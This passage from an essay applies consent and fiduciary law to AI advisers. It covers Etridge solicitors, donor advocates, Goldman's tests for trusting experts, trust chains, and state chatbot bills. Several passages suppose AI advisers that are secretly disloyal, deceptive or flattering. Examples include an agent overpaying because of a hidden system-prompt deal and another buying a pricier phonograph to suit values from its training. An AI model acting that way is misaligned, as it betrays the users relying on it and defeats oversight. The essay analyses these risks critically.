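English law requires a different kind of adviser when someone offers her home as security for another person's debts. Typically, a husband wants a bank loan for his business and his wife must agree to put the house at risk. He may have pressured or misled her into signing, which the law calls undue influence. The current rules come from *Royal Bank of Scotland v. Etridge (AP)* (2001), in which the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, dealt with eight such disputes together.

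Lord Nicholls set out the steps in the leading opinion. Unless the bank itself explains the risks to the wife, it must write to her directly, ask her to name a solicitor and send that solicitor the relevant facts about her husband's finances. It must also tell her that it wants her to take advice so that she cannot later dispute that the documents bind her. The solicitor meets her without her husband and explains in plain language how much she could owe, that she could lose the house or go bankrupt, and that the bank might increase the loan without asking her. He makes clear that the choice is hers and asks whether she wants to go ahead or would rather negotiate. If she agrees, he confirms to the bank that he has explained all this.

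If the solicitor thinks the deal is bad for the wife, he must give his reasons, but he cannot veto it, and she may still sign for reasons of her own. He should refuse to act only in exceptional cases, where someone is plainly doing her a grievous wrong. He does not have to satisfy himself that she is free from pressure. Lord Nicholls thought that such an inquiry would be intrusive and inconclusive, and that the husband would end up paying for it. Partly to save the husband money, he also allowed the same solicitor to act for both spouses unless their interests conflict.

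The results have been poor. Lord Nicholls found the quality of the legal advice the most disturbing feature of some of the cases. Some of the wives did not know that they had a solicitor, according to Mondaq's *For richer for poorer until debt do us part*. For *Commerce over care*, Rowan (2025) interviewed 22 solicitors who give this advice, and most described it as a box-ticking exercise aimed at completing the transaction. The sample is small, but the solicitors were describing their own work and had little reason to make it sound worse than it was.

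Good explanations would not have helped every wife, because a woman may fully understand the risk and still feel unable to refuse. Rowan cites a 1997 study by Belinda Fehlberg in which wives said they had signed because they felt they had no choice but to do as their husbands told them.

The arrangement protects the bank more reliably than it protects the wife. If the solicitor advises her badly, she can sue him, but the bank can normally still take the house unless it knew or should have realised something was wrong. Banks evidently value this protection. Rowan (2025), in *Economic abuse, the bank, and the devil in the detail*, reports that many now insist on legal advice even for business guarantors, for whom the House of Lords did not require it.

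In June 2025 the UK Supreme Court's *Waller-Edwards (Appellant) v One Savings Bank Plc (Respondent)* (2025) extended the rules to loans taken partly for joint purposes and partly to pay one borrower's own debts. Catherine Waller-Edwards and her partner had remortgaged their home for £384,000, and the bank knew that £39,500 would clear his car loan and credit card. Three lower courts had treated the loan as joint borrowing. The Supreme Court held unanimously that the bank should have followed the *Etridge* steps, because more than a trivial part of the loan paid off one partner's debts. More people will now receive advice, but Rowan had warned a few months earlier that this would achieve little unless the advice improved.

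Like a bank, a proposer might want an adviser involved so that the consent is binding. If the adviser's confirmation is enough to bind Ines, the proposer has an interest in obtaining it and much less interest in whether the advice was good.

### The living donor's advocate

Someone who gives a kidney to a relative has an operation that does nothing for her own health, in a hospital whose transplant team wants the organ for another patient. Since 2007, US federal rules have required transplant centres that use living donors to provide those donors with an independent advocate. The advocate must not routinely take part in transplants and must know about donation, medical ethics, informed consent and the pressure that families can exert. The advocate advises and represents the donor, protects the donor's interests, tries to ensure that the donor's decision is informed and free from coercion,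 and must respect that decision.

The advocate is independent of the recipient's team, but usually not of the hospital, which appoints and pays her. If hospitals choose and train their advocates differently, one hospital might accept a donor whom another would turn away. To find out whether advocates improve donors' understanding, researchers would have to test the donors rather than rely on the advocates' accounts of their own work.

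The doctor, the solicitor and the advocate can all describe the important effects in ordinary words. A wife who hears that she could lose her house knows what that would mean, and she can tell whether the solicitor has answered her question. Ines's adviser can only tell her that the further change is acceptable or estimate how bad it would be, so she has to rely much more on its competence and loyalty.

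### The regress argument

This reliance invites an objection:

1. If Ines relies on an adviser in place of her own understanding, her consent is valid only if her trust in the adviser is warranted.
2. Her trust is warranted only if she has evidence that the adviser is competent and loyal.
3. She cannot judge that evidence herself.
4. If a second adviser judges it for her, she needs warranted trust in the second adviser, and the same problem arises again.

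If all four premises are true, no number of advisers can make her consent valid.

Premise 1 is plausible on Dougherty's account, which requires some knowledge of the size of a risk. Ines needs the advice to know roughly how bad the further change could be. If she got the figure of two healthy years by rolling dice, she would not know how bad it could be, even if the figure happened to be right. Someone who thinks that consent requires only a basic description will reject premise 1, since a patient who foolishly trusts a quack has still agreed to the injection he gives her.

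Premise 2 is more controversial, because some philosophers think that trust can be reasonable without evidence. Goldman (2001) discusses several of them in *Experts*. John Hardwig holds that laypeople can gain knowledge from experts even though they trust them blindly. Tyler Burge holds that a person may accept whatever someone presents to her as true, if she understands it and has no stronger reason to doubt it. Burge's principle does not entitle Ines to accept statements about the nature of the further change, because she cannot understand them. It could entitle her to accept the statement that the change is no worse than losing two healthy years, which she does understand.

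Goldman replies that evidence about a speaker can strengthen or destroy any default entitlement to believe them. For example, a man sitting in a parked car with his eyes shut may reasonably believe someone's descriptions of the passing traffic until he opens his eyes and sees that the speaker is wearing a blindfold. Default trust also fails when two experts contradict each other, because nobody can reasonably believe both. Ines has more reason than most people to look for evidence about her adviser, because a disloyal one could do her permanent harm.

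### What a novice can check

Goldman mainly disputes premise 3. A novice who cannot judge what an expert says may still be able to judge the expert. He lists five kinds of evidence that a novice can use: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, assessments by third parties, signs of bias, and past success. He had human experts in mind, and some of this evidence is much weaker when the adviser is far more capable than any human.

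Arguments are the least useful to Ines. Goldman distinguishes statements that a novice understands but cannot verify from statements she does not understand, and an argument about the nature of the further change would consist largely of the second kind. He thinks a novice can still learn something from how a debate goes, because an expert who rebuts every objection while her opponent leaves hers unanswered probably knows more. Levy (2024), in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, replies that a well-prepared debater will usually look better than a genuine expert who is not also a skilled debater. An advanced AI system might argue fluently for either side, so its fluency should count for almost nothing unless experiments show that such debates favour the truth.

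Agreement helps only when the advisers are at least partly independent. Goldman shows this with Bayes' theorem, the rule for updating a belief in the light of evidence. Let H be the claim that the further change would not seriously harm Ines, X the event that her adviser endorses H, and Y the event that another system does. Hearing only from her adviser, she should multiply her odds on H by

P(X | H) / P(X | not-H).

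When the other system agrees, she should multiply them again by

P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not-H).

If Y copies X, both probabilities in the second fraction are 1, so the agreement changes nothing. The agreement also changes nothing if Y follows X only 80% of the time, as long as that rate is the same whether H is true or false.

Suppose Ines starts at even odds on H, and her adviser endorses H in 90% of the cases where it is true and 10% of those where it is false. The adviser's endorsement raises her confidence to 90%. A second endorsement from an independent system with the same accuracy would raise it to almost 99%, while endorsements from a thousand copies of her adviser would leave it at 90%. The effect of endorsements from different companies' systems is probably in between, because their developers use similar data and methods.

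Coady argues in *When experts disagree* that Goldman's principle is not true in general and that its proof contains an illegitimate assumption. The case for counting followers is stronger for people than for copies of an AI system, because a person may have been good at choosing whom to follow, while a copy has made no such choice.

Third-party assessments include licences, degrees and ratings. Goldman explains that a credential shows established experts were satisfied with someone's grasp of their methods and the field's basic facts. Human examiners could assess Ines's adviser on human medicine, but not on a concept that no human has. Another AI system would have to do that, which brings back the regress. Levy sees a similar problem with human experts, since people who disagree about whom to trust are also likely to disagree about who is fit to judge.

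Evidence of bias is more useful. Goldman describes a study of economic analyses of new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of the analyses funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. A reader could have been suspicious of the company-funded analyses without knowing any oncology. Ines can likewise ask who built the adviser, who pays for it, and whether any of them profits if she accepts. The answers could give her good reason to distrust it. Reassuring answers would be weaker evidence that she can trust it, because training might have given the adviser aims that nobody intended and no contract reveals. A bias shared by all such systems would be even harder to find, because asking another system would not expose it.

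Goldman thinks past success may be the best evidence of expertise. Anyone may later be able to check a prediction that only experts can make today. His example is a forecast that there will be an eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130. Few people can work out now whether it is right, but anyone in Santa Fe that day will be able to see for themselves. Similarly, patients can see whether a treatment worked without knowing how the doctor chose it. Repeated success is unlikely to be guesswork when there are thousands of possible answers.

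Ines could use this test on much of what her adviser tells her. She could ask it to predict blood results, recovery times and deaths among earlier patients, and have someone else record how many predictions were right. If it made 300 such predictions without an error, she could be about 95% confident that its error rate was below 1%, as long as the next prediction was of the same kind and the adviser had no reason to treat it differently.

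The further change is different because no human could check the adviser's account of its nature, even after the treatment. In Levy's more familiar example, working brakes show that a mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. People who have had the treatment could tell Ines whether they are in pain or still care about their families, and she could compare their reports with the adviser's predictions. But they could not tell her whether the adviser had described the rest of the change correctly.

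Levy argues that she should not rely even on the remaining evidence, because novices need expertise to use Goldman's tests properly. Judging whether scientists are too dependent on one another, for example, takes detailed knowledge of their field. Novices do apply such tests, but mostly to extend their trust from sources they already believe to new ones. The tests work well for people who trusted the right sources to begin with and badly for everyone else. Levy compares novices who try to settle expert disputes this way to experts who judge fields other than their own.

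Levy's argument is strongest for long-running public disputes, such as climate change, where well-funded sceptics have learned to imitate every sign of expertise. It is weaker where nobody has tried to fake the evidence, and Levy accepts that comparing repair records can help someone choose a mechanic. Ines could be in either situation. An honest adviser would leave useful evidence of its competence, but a disloyal one might be a better imitator than any human. Goldman's tests therefore weaken premise 3 more for competence than for loyalty, and more for effects Ines can observe than for the change itself.

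### Chains of trust

Ines has to rely on others to judge the adviser, but premise 4 does not mean that she must keep looking for advisers forever, because she already trusts some people on good grounds. She might have known her doctor for twenty years, and the doctor might know an engineer who has tested the adviser. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that human trust-chains like this could let nonexperts rely on AI systems. Each person would trust an authority who could verify that a particular system is honest and objective, and people could reach a consensus if the different systems agreed.

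A chain is less reliable than its links. If Ines's chain has five links, each with a 95% chance of being sound, and failures are independent, then the whole chain has a 0.95^5, or about 77%, chance of being sound. Two such chains with no link in common would both fail only about 5% of the time. But if both led back to the same laboratory, a mistake there could make both fail at once. Ines would do better to look for a second chain that ends somewhere else than to add more people to the first.

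The last link is the hardest to secure. Bostrom and Shulman say that humans would find it difficult to verify that an AI system is trustworthy even if it is, particularly if the system can think strategically. If an engineer doesn't know how to test the system for trustworthiness, a doctor's personal knowledge of the engineer can't make up for that.

They discuss a related problem in treaties between rival powers. The rivals might want an AI system to enforce an agreement, but the weaker party could not detect a hidden flaw in a system that the stronger one had built. They suggest that the weaker party build the system and the stronger one inspect it. In Ines's case, people she trusts would build her adviser and the proposer would inspect it. The plan fails if the weaker party cannot build a capable enough system, which is a serious danger here because an adviser simple enough for humans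 to verify might be unable to understand the further change.

### Institutions in place of understanding

Another way to end the regress is to rely on an institution that protects people who cannot judge an adviser. Steinberg (2024), in *AI, Radical Ignorance, and the Institutional Approach to Consent*, considers AI services that change how they themselves work over time, so nobody agreeing to the terms can know what the service will later do. He calls this radical ignorance. It also occurs in areas unrelated to AI, where people still seem able to give informed consent. He concludes that consent can be valid without being perfectly informed, provided that institutions protect the person's autonomy.

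*Informed Consent, Autonomy, False Beliefs and Ignorance* argues that ignorance can undermine consent even though, contrary to the common view, it does not make a decision less autonomous. If so, this reasoning may have a gap. An institution might fully protect Ines's autonomy, yet her consent could be invalid because she would still not know enough about what she had permitted. Steinberg could answer that her consent needs to cover only the treatment as the institution limits it. She would then have to understand the limits, which is easier than understanding the change.

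Pozen and Levinson (2026) distinguish legal strategies that strengthen consent from those that accommodate its failure, and question whether either is enough to protect vulnerable people. Requiring a wife to see a solicitor is meant to strengthen her consent. A rule against banks taking a family's only home would protect her even if she understood nothing. A comparable rule for Ines might forbid any treatment its proposer could not reverse, whatever an adviser had certified.

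An institution also leaves evidence that Ines can use. Courts publish their decisions, researchers can interview advisers, and thousands of earlier principals can say what happened to them. Rowan and others used such evidence to discover that an adviser required by law may do little more than fill in a form. Someone must have looked for such failures before Ines decides, though it need not be her. She cannot withdraw from a permanent change, so she would get little protection from an institution that relies mainly on letting people change their minds.

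## Fiduciary duties and whether they can bind AI advisers

Ines can test her adviser's competence more easily than its loyalty. People who rely on trustees, lawyers and doctors have the same problem, which the law addresses mainly by treating such advisers as fiduciaries, who may have to pay if they misuse their power. A fiduciary duty might give Ines a good reason to rely on an adviser that understands the further change, though it would not help her understand the change herself.

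### When a relationship is fiduciary

Some relationships are fiduciary by category, so anyone who becomes a trustee, guardian or legal agent takes on the duties at once. *Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) quotes the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an influential summary of American law, which defines agency as a fiduciary relationship that arises when two people agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control.

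Other relationships become fiduciary because of what happens in them. As Lange (2026) explains in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, one party must have discretion over interests central to the other's welfare, and the other must be unable to protect herself adequately. Employers have such power over employees without being their fiduciaries, so courts also require the powerful party to have undertaken, openly or by implication, to act in the other's interest, and the other to reasonably rely on that undertaking. The undertaking typically binds even if the contract disclaims it.

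Ines could ignore her adviser's recommendation, but the adviser would still have a great deal of power over her choice, because it would decide what she hears about a change she cannot investigate herself. If its maker offers it as an adviser on medical decisions and she relies on that offer, the relationship looks fiduciary.

### What a fiduciary owes

Lange divides a fiduciary's obligations into four duties. Some lawyers treat good faith as part of loyalty, but he thinks this makes little practical difference.

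| Duty | What it demands | How Ines's adviser or its maker could breach it |
|---|---|---|
| Loyalty | Act in the principal's interests, and do not put your own or anyone else's above them | Recommending the treatment because the maker earns a fee if she accepts |
| Care | Bring competent and informed judgement, and find out what you need to know | Never checking what happened to earlier patients |
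| Good faith | Use your authority only for purposes that fit the relationship and the principal's reasonable expectations | Exaggerating the harm because the maker disapproves of extending life |
| Candour | Tell the principal the material facts she needs to protect her interests | Hiding an update that changed how the adviser estimates harm |

The duty of loyalty applies even where the principal's instructions are silent. *AI Agents and the Law* (Riedl and Desai, 2025) gives the example of an agent sent to buy 100 widgets for $10,000. The agent finds them for $9,000, bills the principal for the full $10,000 and keeps the difference. The duty of loyalty forbids this, even though the principal never told the agent not to do it. This is useful to Ines, who could not write detailed instructions about the further change.

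The duty of care includes a duty to investigate. On Lange's account, a developer breaches this duty if it could detect a pattern of harm among its users but doesn't look for it, even if it could not have prevented the harm. It also may not design a system to keep itself ignorant and then cite users' privacy as an excuse.

Good faith can rule out even well-meant decisions. Lange describes a developer that makes its assistant argue with users more often because the developer thinks this is better for them. The change costs the company money, and the company announces and explains it in advance. The company is loyal and candid but still breaches good faith, because users did not authorise it to impose its own view of how they should use the assistant. Similarly, if Ines had chosen an adviser for the way it weighs risks, its maker could not in good faith make the adviser more cautious merely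 because the maker thinks patients should be.

The comprehension gap affects candour more than the other three duties. An adviser can be loyal and act in good faith without Ines understanding anything it knows, and whether it takes enough care depends mostly on its own understanding. Candour is harder because telling Ines a fact achieves little if she cannot understand it. The adviser could tell her who pays its maker, what is likely to happen to her in human terms, and that there is something more it cannot explain.

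### Strict rules and disclosed conflicts

Trust law sets the strictest standard of loyalty. A trustee must act solely for the beneficiary, the person for whom she manages the property. In Lange's example, a trustee invests the trust's money in a venture from which she profits. She has breached her duty even if the venture succeeds, because the wrong lies in making the decision with a conflict of interest. Under the American "no further inquiry" rule, once the beneficiary has proved the conflict, the court does not ask whether the deal was fair.

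A rule like this would help Ines a great deal. Somebody would have to understand the further change to show that her adviser gave bad advice about it, but would need only the accounts to show that the adviser's maker took money from the proposer. Courts can also make a disloyal fiduciary hand over its profit without measuring anyone's loss, though this would not reverse a permanent change.

Other fiduciaries may often act despite a conflict of interest if they disclose it. *Who Does Your AI Work For?* (Erickson, 2026) gives the example of a doctor who recommends a drug trial and must tell the patient about any financial stake he has in the drug's success. A total ban on acting with a conflict would sometimes hurt the people it was meant to protect. For example, a surgeon who invented the best available hip implant earns money whenever she uses it, but her patients would be worse off if she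 had to offer them the second best.

### The circularity of consent to conflicts

A fiduciary with a conflict of interest must usually get the principal's consent as well as disclose the conflict. Under the Restatement, an agent may do something that would otherwise be disloyal if the principal consents after the agent has disclosed the material facts and dealt fairly with her. The consent must cover a specific act, or a type of act that she could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. But Ines needs a fiduciary because she cannot give informed consent to the treatment on her own. If that fiduciary has a conflict, the law's remedy again depends on her informed consent.

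The second request is easier to understand than the first. Ines can grasp that her adviser's maker receives $50,000 if she accepts the treatment. She also needs some idea of how much the payment affects the advice, which is harder to judge. A house seller who learns that her agent has ties to the buyer can look up what similar houses have sold for, but Ines has nothing to check the adviser's account of the further change against.

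In the earlier example, the adviser's endorsement raised Ines's confidence that the change is harmless from 50% to 90%. If the payment makes the adviser endorse 60% of harmful changes instead of 10%, its endorsement should raise her confidence only to 60%. Ines knows about the payment but not whether the adviser endorses 10% or 60% of harmful changes, so in agreeing to the conflict of interest she accepts a risk of unknown size.

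If Ines has a choice of advisers, she can refuse a conflicted one without knowing how far the payment would sway it, and look for another whose maker gains nothing from her answer. She could also reasonably accept a conflict too small to matter, such as when the adviser's maker owns a few of the proposer's shares through a pension fund.

Even people who could understand a disclosure often get little from it. Aguirre, Dempsey and colleagues (2020) argue in *AI loyalty* that companies required to declare their conflicts of interest will either bury the declarations in terms nobody reads or repeat them so often that people dismiss them, as they do with privacy notices. Lange makes a similar point about systems that flatter their users, arguing that a warning at sign-up fails when it matters because people forget it or assume the current conversation is an exception.

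### Flat prohibitions

A rule that forbids a conflict of interest outright does not depend on Ines's understanding. Even trust law usually allows exceptions. A beneficiary can release a trustee by giving informed consent, the person who created the trust can authorise the conflict in advance, and a court can approve it. But a judge could not follow the further change any better than Ines could. To avoid the circle, the law would need a prohibition Ines cannot waive.

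*People-First Chatbot Bill* (Winters, Williams and Bouffard, 2026) is a model law for American legislators that contains both kinds of rule. It would bar a company from using someone's chats to choose or tailor advertisements for them, even with their consent, which would protect people who know nothing about how targeting works. A company could train its models on an adult's chats if the person consented to a separate request in plain language that was as easy to refuse as to accept. This rule, unlike the first, relies on people to judge what they are agreeing to.

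A similar law for advisers like Ines's might forbid their makers from owning part of the proposer's developer, taking instructions from it or accepting any payment that depends on the principal's answer. Inspectors could check compliance from contracts and accounts. Lange describes a related principle in fiduciary law, under which a fiduciary must eliminate a conflict if it can, otherwise neutralise it so that it does not affect the fiduciary's judgement, and stop the activity if it can do neither. None of these steps requires the principal's consent.

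Prohibitions have two main drawbacks. They might leave Ines with no adviser at all, since only a few companies may be able to build a system that understands the further change, and one of them might have built the proposer. They also cover only the conflicts that lawmakers thought of. Riedl and Desai imagine an AI agent that must buy a phonograph for under $500. It finds two identical phonographs and buys the more expensive one because its seller has promised to help end animal cruelty, a cause that fits the values the agent acquired in training. Nobody has paid a commission, so a ban on commissions would not prevent this.

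An open-ended duty of loyalty would cover the phonograph, but someone would have to judge whether the agent had served the buyer's interests. That is easy when comparing two prices for the same product, but very hard when evaluating a change that no human understands. Prohibitions therefore seem better for conflicts that people can describe in advance. A general duty is still worth having for other conflicts, even if courts can enforce it only occasionally.

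Some legal scholars would object to taking the choice away from Ines. Frank Easterbrook and Daniel Fischel regard fiduciary duties as default contract terms, the ones the parties would have chosen if they had bargained over them. On that view, a competent adult should normally be free to trade the protection for something she values more. But the case for letting people bargain is much weaker when one of them cannot tell what she is giving up.

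### Information fiduciaries

Legal scholars began applying these ideas to technology companies before AI advisers existed. In 2016 Jack Balkin, a constitutional lawyer, proposed treating online companies as information fiduciaries. Doctors and lawyers learn sensitive facts about their patients and clients and may not use those facts against them. Online companies also know a great deal about their users, who cannot see what happens to their data, so Balkin thought the companies should owe similar, though more limited, duties.

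In 2019 Lina Khan and David Pozen argued that companies funded by advertising have a structural conflict of interest, because they earn more by collecting data and holding people's attention, and their directors already owe duties to shareholders. They also doubted that anyone could enforce fiduciary duties at the scale on which these companies operate, and worried that the reassuring label "fiduciary" would prevent stronger measures.

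Balkin replied in 2020 that directors must pursue profit within the law, so a new legal duty to users would limit what shareholders could demand. This answers the objection about directors' duties, but the company still has the same commercial reason to do as little as the law allows. Lange replies by applying fiduciary duties only to AI assistants that people come to rely on over time, and he recommends these duties alongside regulation and competition policy.

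Balkin's proposal would help Ines only a little. It would stop a company from using her medical records against her, but an adviser could keep everything she said secret and still recommend a treatment that was bad for her.

### AI loyalty

Aguirre and colleagues address the advice and actions of AI systems as well as data. They call a system loyal to the degree that its designers minimise conflicts of interest, make them transparent and put users' interests first. They agree with critics that information fiduciaries could keep their existing business models, and they want those models to change so that a company's revenue depends on whether people use the assistant, not on what it does for them. For example, the company could charge a subscription or include the assistant in the price of a phone. Similarly, the maker of Ines's adviser could charge the same fee whether she accepts or refuses,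 which would remove a conflict without asking her to consent to it.

Aguirre and colleagues consider several ways to bring this about through law. Legislatures could require companies to disclose conflicts, regulators could treat hidden conflicts as deceptive trade practices, and courts could read a promise of loyalty into contracts, much as they already read in a promise that goods are fit to sell. They doubt that competition would be enough, because consumers often prefer speed or a low price to transparency. They suggest that the law might distinguish clear disloyalty, such as a bad recommendation that earns the maker a kickback, from cases where the user's interests are uncertain. Ines would have a good claim if the maker of her adviser took a kickback, but a much weaker one if the adviser misjudged how bad the further change would be.

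In Ines's case, an assistant cannot fully meet two of their criteria for loyalty. They want its decisions to be explainable to the user, but it cannot explain the further change to her. They would also like it to learn the user's values from past choices, but none of Ines's past choices shows what she would think of something she cannot conceive of.

The phonograph case shows that an agent can favour something other than its user's interests without gaining anything itself. Aguirre and colleagues are therefore too optimistic in expecting a loyal AI system to be more faithful than a human fiduciary because it presumably has no salary or pride to protect.

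### Agency law as a guide to design

Riedl and Desai describe an "agentic loyalty problem". In their example, a user asks an AI agent to buy a product for less than $500. The agent finds one seller offering it for $450 and another for $425, but buys it for $450 because the company that runs the agent has a deal with that seller. The company can arrange this through the system prompt, which contains instructions that the user normally does not see. Riedl and Desai point out that OpenAI's published rules from February 2025 ranked such instructions above the user's.

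A human agent who did this would have broken the duty of loyalty. AI developers commonly train their models to be helpful, honest and harmless, and the AI agent might seem to meet those goals because the user got the item within budget and suffered no obvious harm. Riedl and Desai therefore want developers to add loyalty to their training goals.

In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2025) use agency law as a list of harms to avoid and goals to meet; they do not want courts simply to treat software as a human agent. They ask engineers to find the means, some of which may control software better than the law controls people. For example, an online shop's payment system can reject an AI agent's purchase if it exceeds the user's credit limit.

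Kolt is less confident that the usual remedies will work. People control human agents by paying them for good results, watching them and punishing them. He thinks all three may fail with AI agents that act very fast and make decisions nobody can interpret. Ines's adviser is an extreme case, because she could study its reasoning for years without finding the equivalent of the $425 offer, which the shopper could discover with a quick search.

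### The developer as fiduciary

Lange places the duties on the developer. An assistant designed to advise or support people appears to act for them, and he treats this design as the developer's undertaking to do so. The system's purpose, how much it invites people to disclose, and how long they are meant to use it can all strengthen the undertaking. Once a relationship is fiduciary, all four duties apply, but they are more demanding for a companion than for an office tool.

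His account also shows how hard a conflict can be to remove. A financial adviser's commission is separate from her advice, so her firm could stop paying it. If a company trains an assistant to keep people talking, the conflict is part of the training target itself. Lange proposes separating the staff responsible for engagement from those who design the assistant's behaviour, keeping records of their decisions and letting outsiders review the training. If these measures cannot neutralise the conflict, he thinks the conflicted activity must stop.

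An adviser can have a conflict of interest even if the proposer pays it nothing. Developers often train assistants on people's ratings, which rewards answers that people like. Lange regards this as a failure of care, because approval is an imperfect guide to people's interests. It becomes disloyal if the developer knows about the problem and doesn't fix it because doing so would reduce engagement. Ines badly wants twenty more healthy years, so an adviser trained to please her might recommend the treatment even if nobody gained from the recommendation.

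Lange limits his argument to extended use, but Ines might consult the adviser only once, about a decision she can never undo. A client can rely on a lawyer's loyalty from the first meeting, and there is no obvious reason to give Ines less protection. Lange's emphasis on systems built for sensitive advice suggests that he could extend his argument to her, although he does not.

Erickson reaches a similar conclusion from the way chatbots talk. When a company designs a system to seem attentive and understanding, people treat it as a trusted adviser, so it should meet an adviser's standards. Those standards require it to disclose conflicts of interest, eliminate them or, if they are serious enough, refuse to answer. This is a good reason to regulate friendly chatbots, but Ines would depend just as much on an adviser that presented its estimates in a table.

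### Who would bear the duty

Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026) sets out the Australian legal scholar Adrian McCullagh's argument that AI systems cannot bear fiduciary duties under current law. Current AI systems have no legal personality, which means the law does not recognise them as holders of rights and duties. McCullagh concludes that they cannot give legal assent, hold property, act as fiduciaries or bear responsibility. The Restatement's definition supports him, since it requires the agent to agree.

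Legislatures could change the law. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026) describes a proposal by Anat Lior to amend agency law so that it recognises computer programs as agents. Companies already have legal duties without being human, but they also have assets that a court can seize and directors whom it can question. If Ines's adviser had neither, she could win a case against it and get nothing. Developers can still train an AI system to behave as a good fiduciary would, as long as a person or company is responsible for its failures.

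The duties would most obviously fall on the developer that trains the adviser and the operator that offers it to patients. Lange argues that each party's duties depend on what it controls. Whoever sets the training goals owes loyalty in choosing them, and whoever monitors and updates the system owes care and good faith in doing so. If a clinic ran Ines's adviser and secretly instructed it to favour treatments that the clinic sells, the clinic would be responsible for that instruction. If the developer had trained the model to flatter patients, the developer would be responsible for that training. There might be no fiduciary if Ines ran a freely downloadable model on her own computer, a case that Lange leaves open.

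A company could fulfil most of these duties without understanding the further change. It could refuse payments from the proposer, test the adviser and tell Ines about updates. Candour is again the difficulty, because the adviser may hold material facts that no employee can understand. The company could build the adviser to report such facts as far as human language allows, but its staff could not tell whether a report was complete.

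The adviser might also fail even if its maker is loyal. McCullagh considers AI systems that criminals hack or manipulate. Developers and operators are ordinarily liable only if they contributed to the risk, for instance through poor security, so some victims would get no compensation. He suggests that legislatures consider compulsory insurance or liability without fault.

Alternatively, a human trustee could agree to act for Ines, choose the adviser, insist on a flat fee and pay for independent tests, and a court could remove her if she took a bribe. American trust law already lets trustees delegate investment decisions to experts they select and monitor carefully. But the trustee could not judge the adviser's account of the further change, so she would add far more protection against disloyalty than against error.

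These arrangements work best together. The developer and the operator should each owe duties for what they control, because only they can remove the conflicts built into the system. A trustee could monitor them and sue on Ines's behalf, since she might be unable or unwilling to do so herself after the treatment.

### What legislatures have done

As of December 2026, no American state appears to have enacted a general duty of loyalty for AI agents. The European Union's AI Act bans certain manipulative techniques, but it does not make AI companies fiduciaries.

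North Carolina has come closest to imposing fiduciary duties on chatbots. Senate Bill 624 would have required chatbots that deal substantially with health information to have a licence and put users' best interests first. It was still in committee in March 2026, according to *Paging Dr. Chatbot* (2026). A successor, *Senate Bill 963* (2026), went to committee in May. Senators also shelved an amendment that would have added a duty of loyalty for chatbots to another bill (*Amendment House Bill 301*, 2026). In *AI Companions Risk Over Regulation With State Legislation* (2025), ITIF calls the state's approach sweeping and prefers narrower measures, such as involving licensed professionals in designing and testing mental health chatbots.

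Senate Bill 963 would place the duty on companies that provide chatbots. The companies could not design chatbots in ways that significantly conflict with users' best interests, which the bill defines as interests affected by entrusting the company with "data, labor, or attention". It isn't clear that this would include Ines's interest in what the treatment does to her. Companies would also have to show how their health chatbots compare with human experts, but there are no human experts on the further change. At the start of each new interaction, users would have to confirm that they understood the chatbot's identity and limitations, for example by clicking a button marked "I understand". Ines could truthfully click it because she knows she is talking to a machine, but doing so would not help her understand its advice.

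The laws that states have passed mostly forbid or require particular things. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found that twelve states had passed laws on companion chatbots by September. The laws' common themes were telling people that they are talking to an AI, protecting children, responding to crises and preventing false claims about licensed professional services. Marc Levy (2026), in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, reports that New York then went further with a law, signed on 28 October, that prohibits about a dozen defined features when a companion chatbot talks to anyone under 18. The state attorney general can sue companies that break it, and a court could shut the chatbot down. These laws would do little to help a 58-year-old decide on a treatment.

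The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 pending chatbot bills in 37 states. Its categories include advertising, independent audits and designs that maximise engagement, but not loyalty, which suggests that few legislators have proposed a duty of loyalty.

Some prohibitions could even make a fiduciary claim harder to establish. The model bill by Winters and colleagues would stop companies from implying that a chatbot's output is equivalent to advice from a doctor, a lawyer or a "certified financial fiduciary". This protects people from false claims, but a company that obeyed it could argue that it had never undertaken to act as anyone's adviser, and on Lange's account the duties arise from that undertaking.

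Professionals keep their existing duties when they use AI. American investment firms that advise clients through software already owe those clients fiduciary duties. Legal Theory Blog's *Lo & Ross on Large Language Models and Fiduciary Duty* (2026) describes a research agenda for building the duties of care and loyalty into language models that give financial advice. If Ines consulted a doctor who used the AI adviser, the doctor would still owe her loyalty and could not excuse a hidden payment from the proposer by saying that the software had made the recommendation.

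## Surrogate decisions in medicine

An adviser completely loyal to Ines could still not know whether to recommend what she would choose if she could follow the whole proposal or what would be best for her. Families and doctors face the same question when a patient cannot decide for herself, which happens often. Howard, Rivlin and colleagues (2022), in *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, cite a study in which 47.4% of hospital patients aged 65 or over needed a surrogate's involvement two days after admission.

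### Directive, substituted judgment, best interests

Suppose a woman is in a coma after a stroke and her kidneys fail. Her doctors can start dialysis or let her die. Her surrogate, usually a relative, goes through three standards in order. If she left an advance directive, a document that states which treatments she would want or refuse if she lost capacity, and it covers dialysis in a coma, the surrogate follows it. Otherwise, the surrogate uses substituted judgment, trying to make the decision she would have made if she had capacity. If nobody knows enough about her to do that, the surrogate uses the best interests standard and chooses what would be best for her.

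This order puts the evidence closest to the patient's own choice first. A directive is a decision she made herself. Substituted judgment relies on the values she held while she could still decide, and so respects what bioethicists call her former autonomy. Wilkinson, Savulescu and Earp (2026), in *Paediatric Preference Prediction*, divide substituted judgment into a counterfactual question (what would the patient have decided in these circumstances if she had capacity?) and a normative claim (the surrogate ought to act on the answer).

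The best interests standard comes last because it depends on other people's idea of what is good for the patient. It still leaves room for the patient's preferences. Refolo, Sacchini and colleagues (2025) point out in *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* that respecting someone's preferences is often strong evidence of their well-being, or even part of it. Substituted judgment and best interests diverge most when a patient has unusual values. If a Jehovah's Witness arrives unconscious and bleeding, substituted judgment may rule out the transfusion that would save his life.

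Most people never write a directive, and directives often do not cover the situation that arises. Surrogates therefore have to rely heavily on substituted judgment.

### Objections to the order

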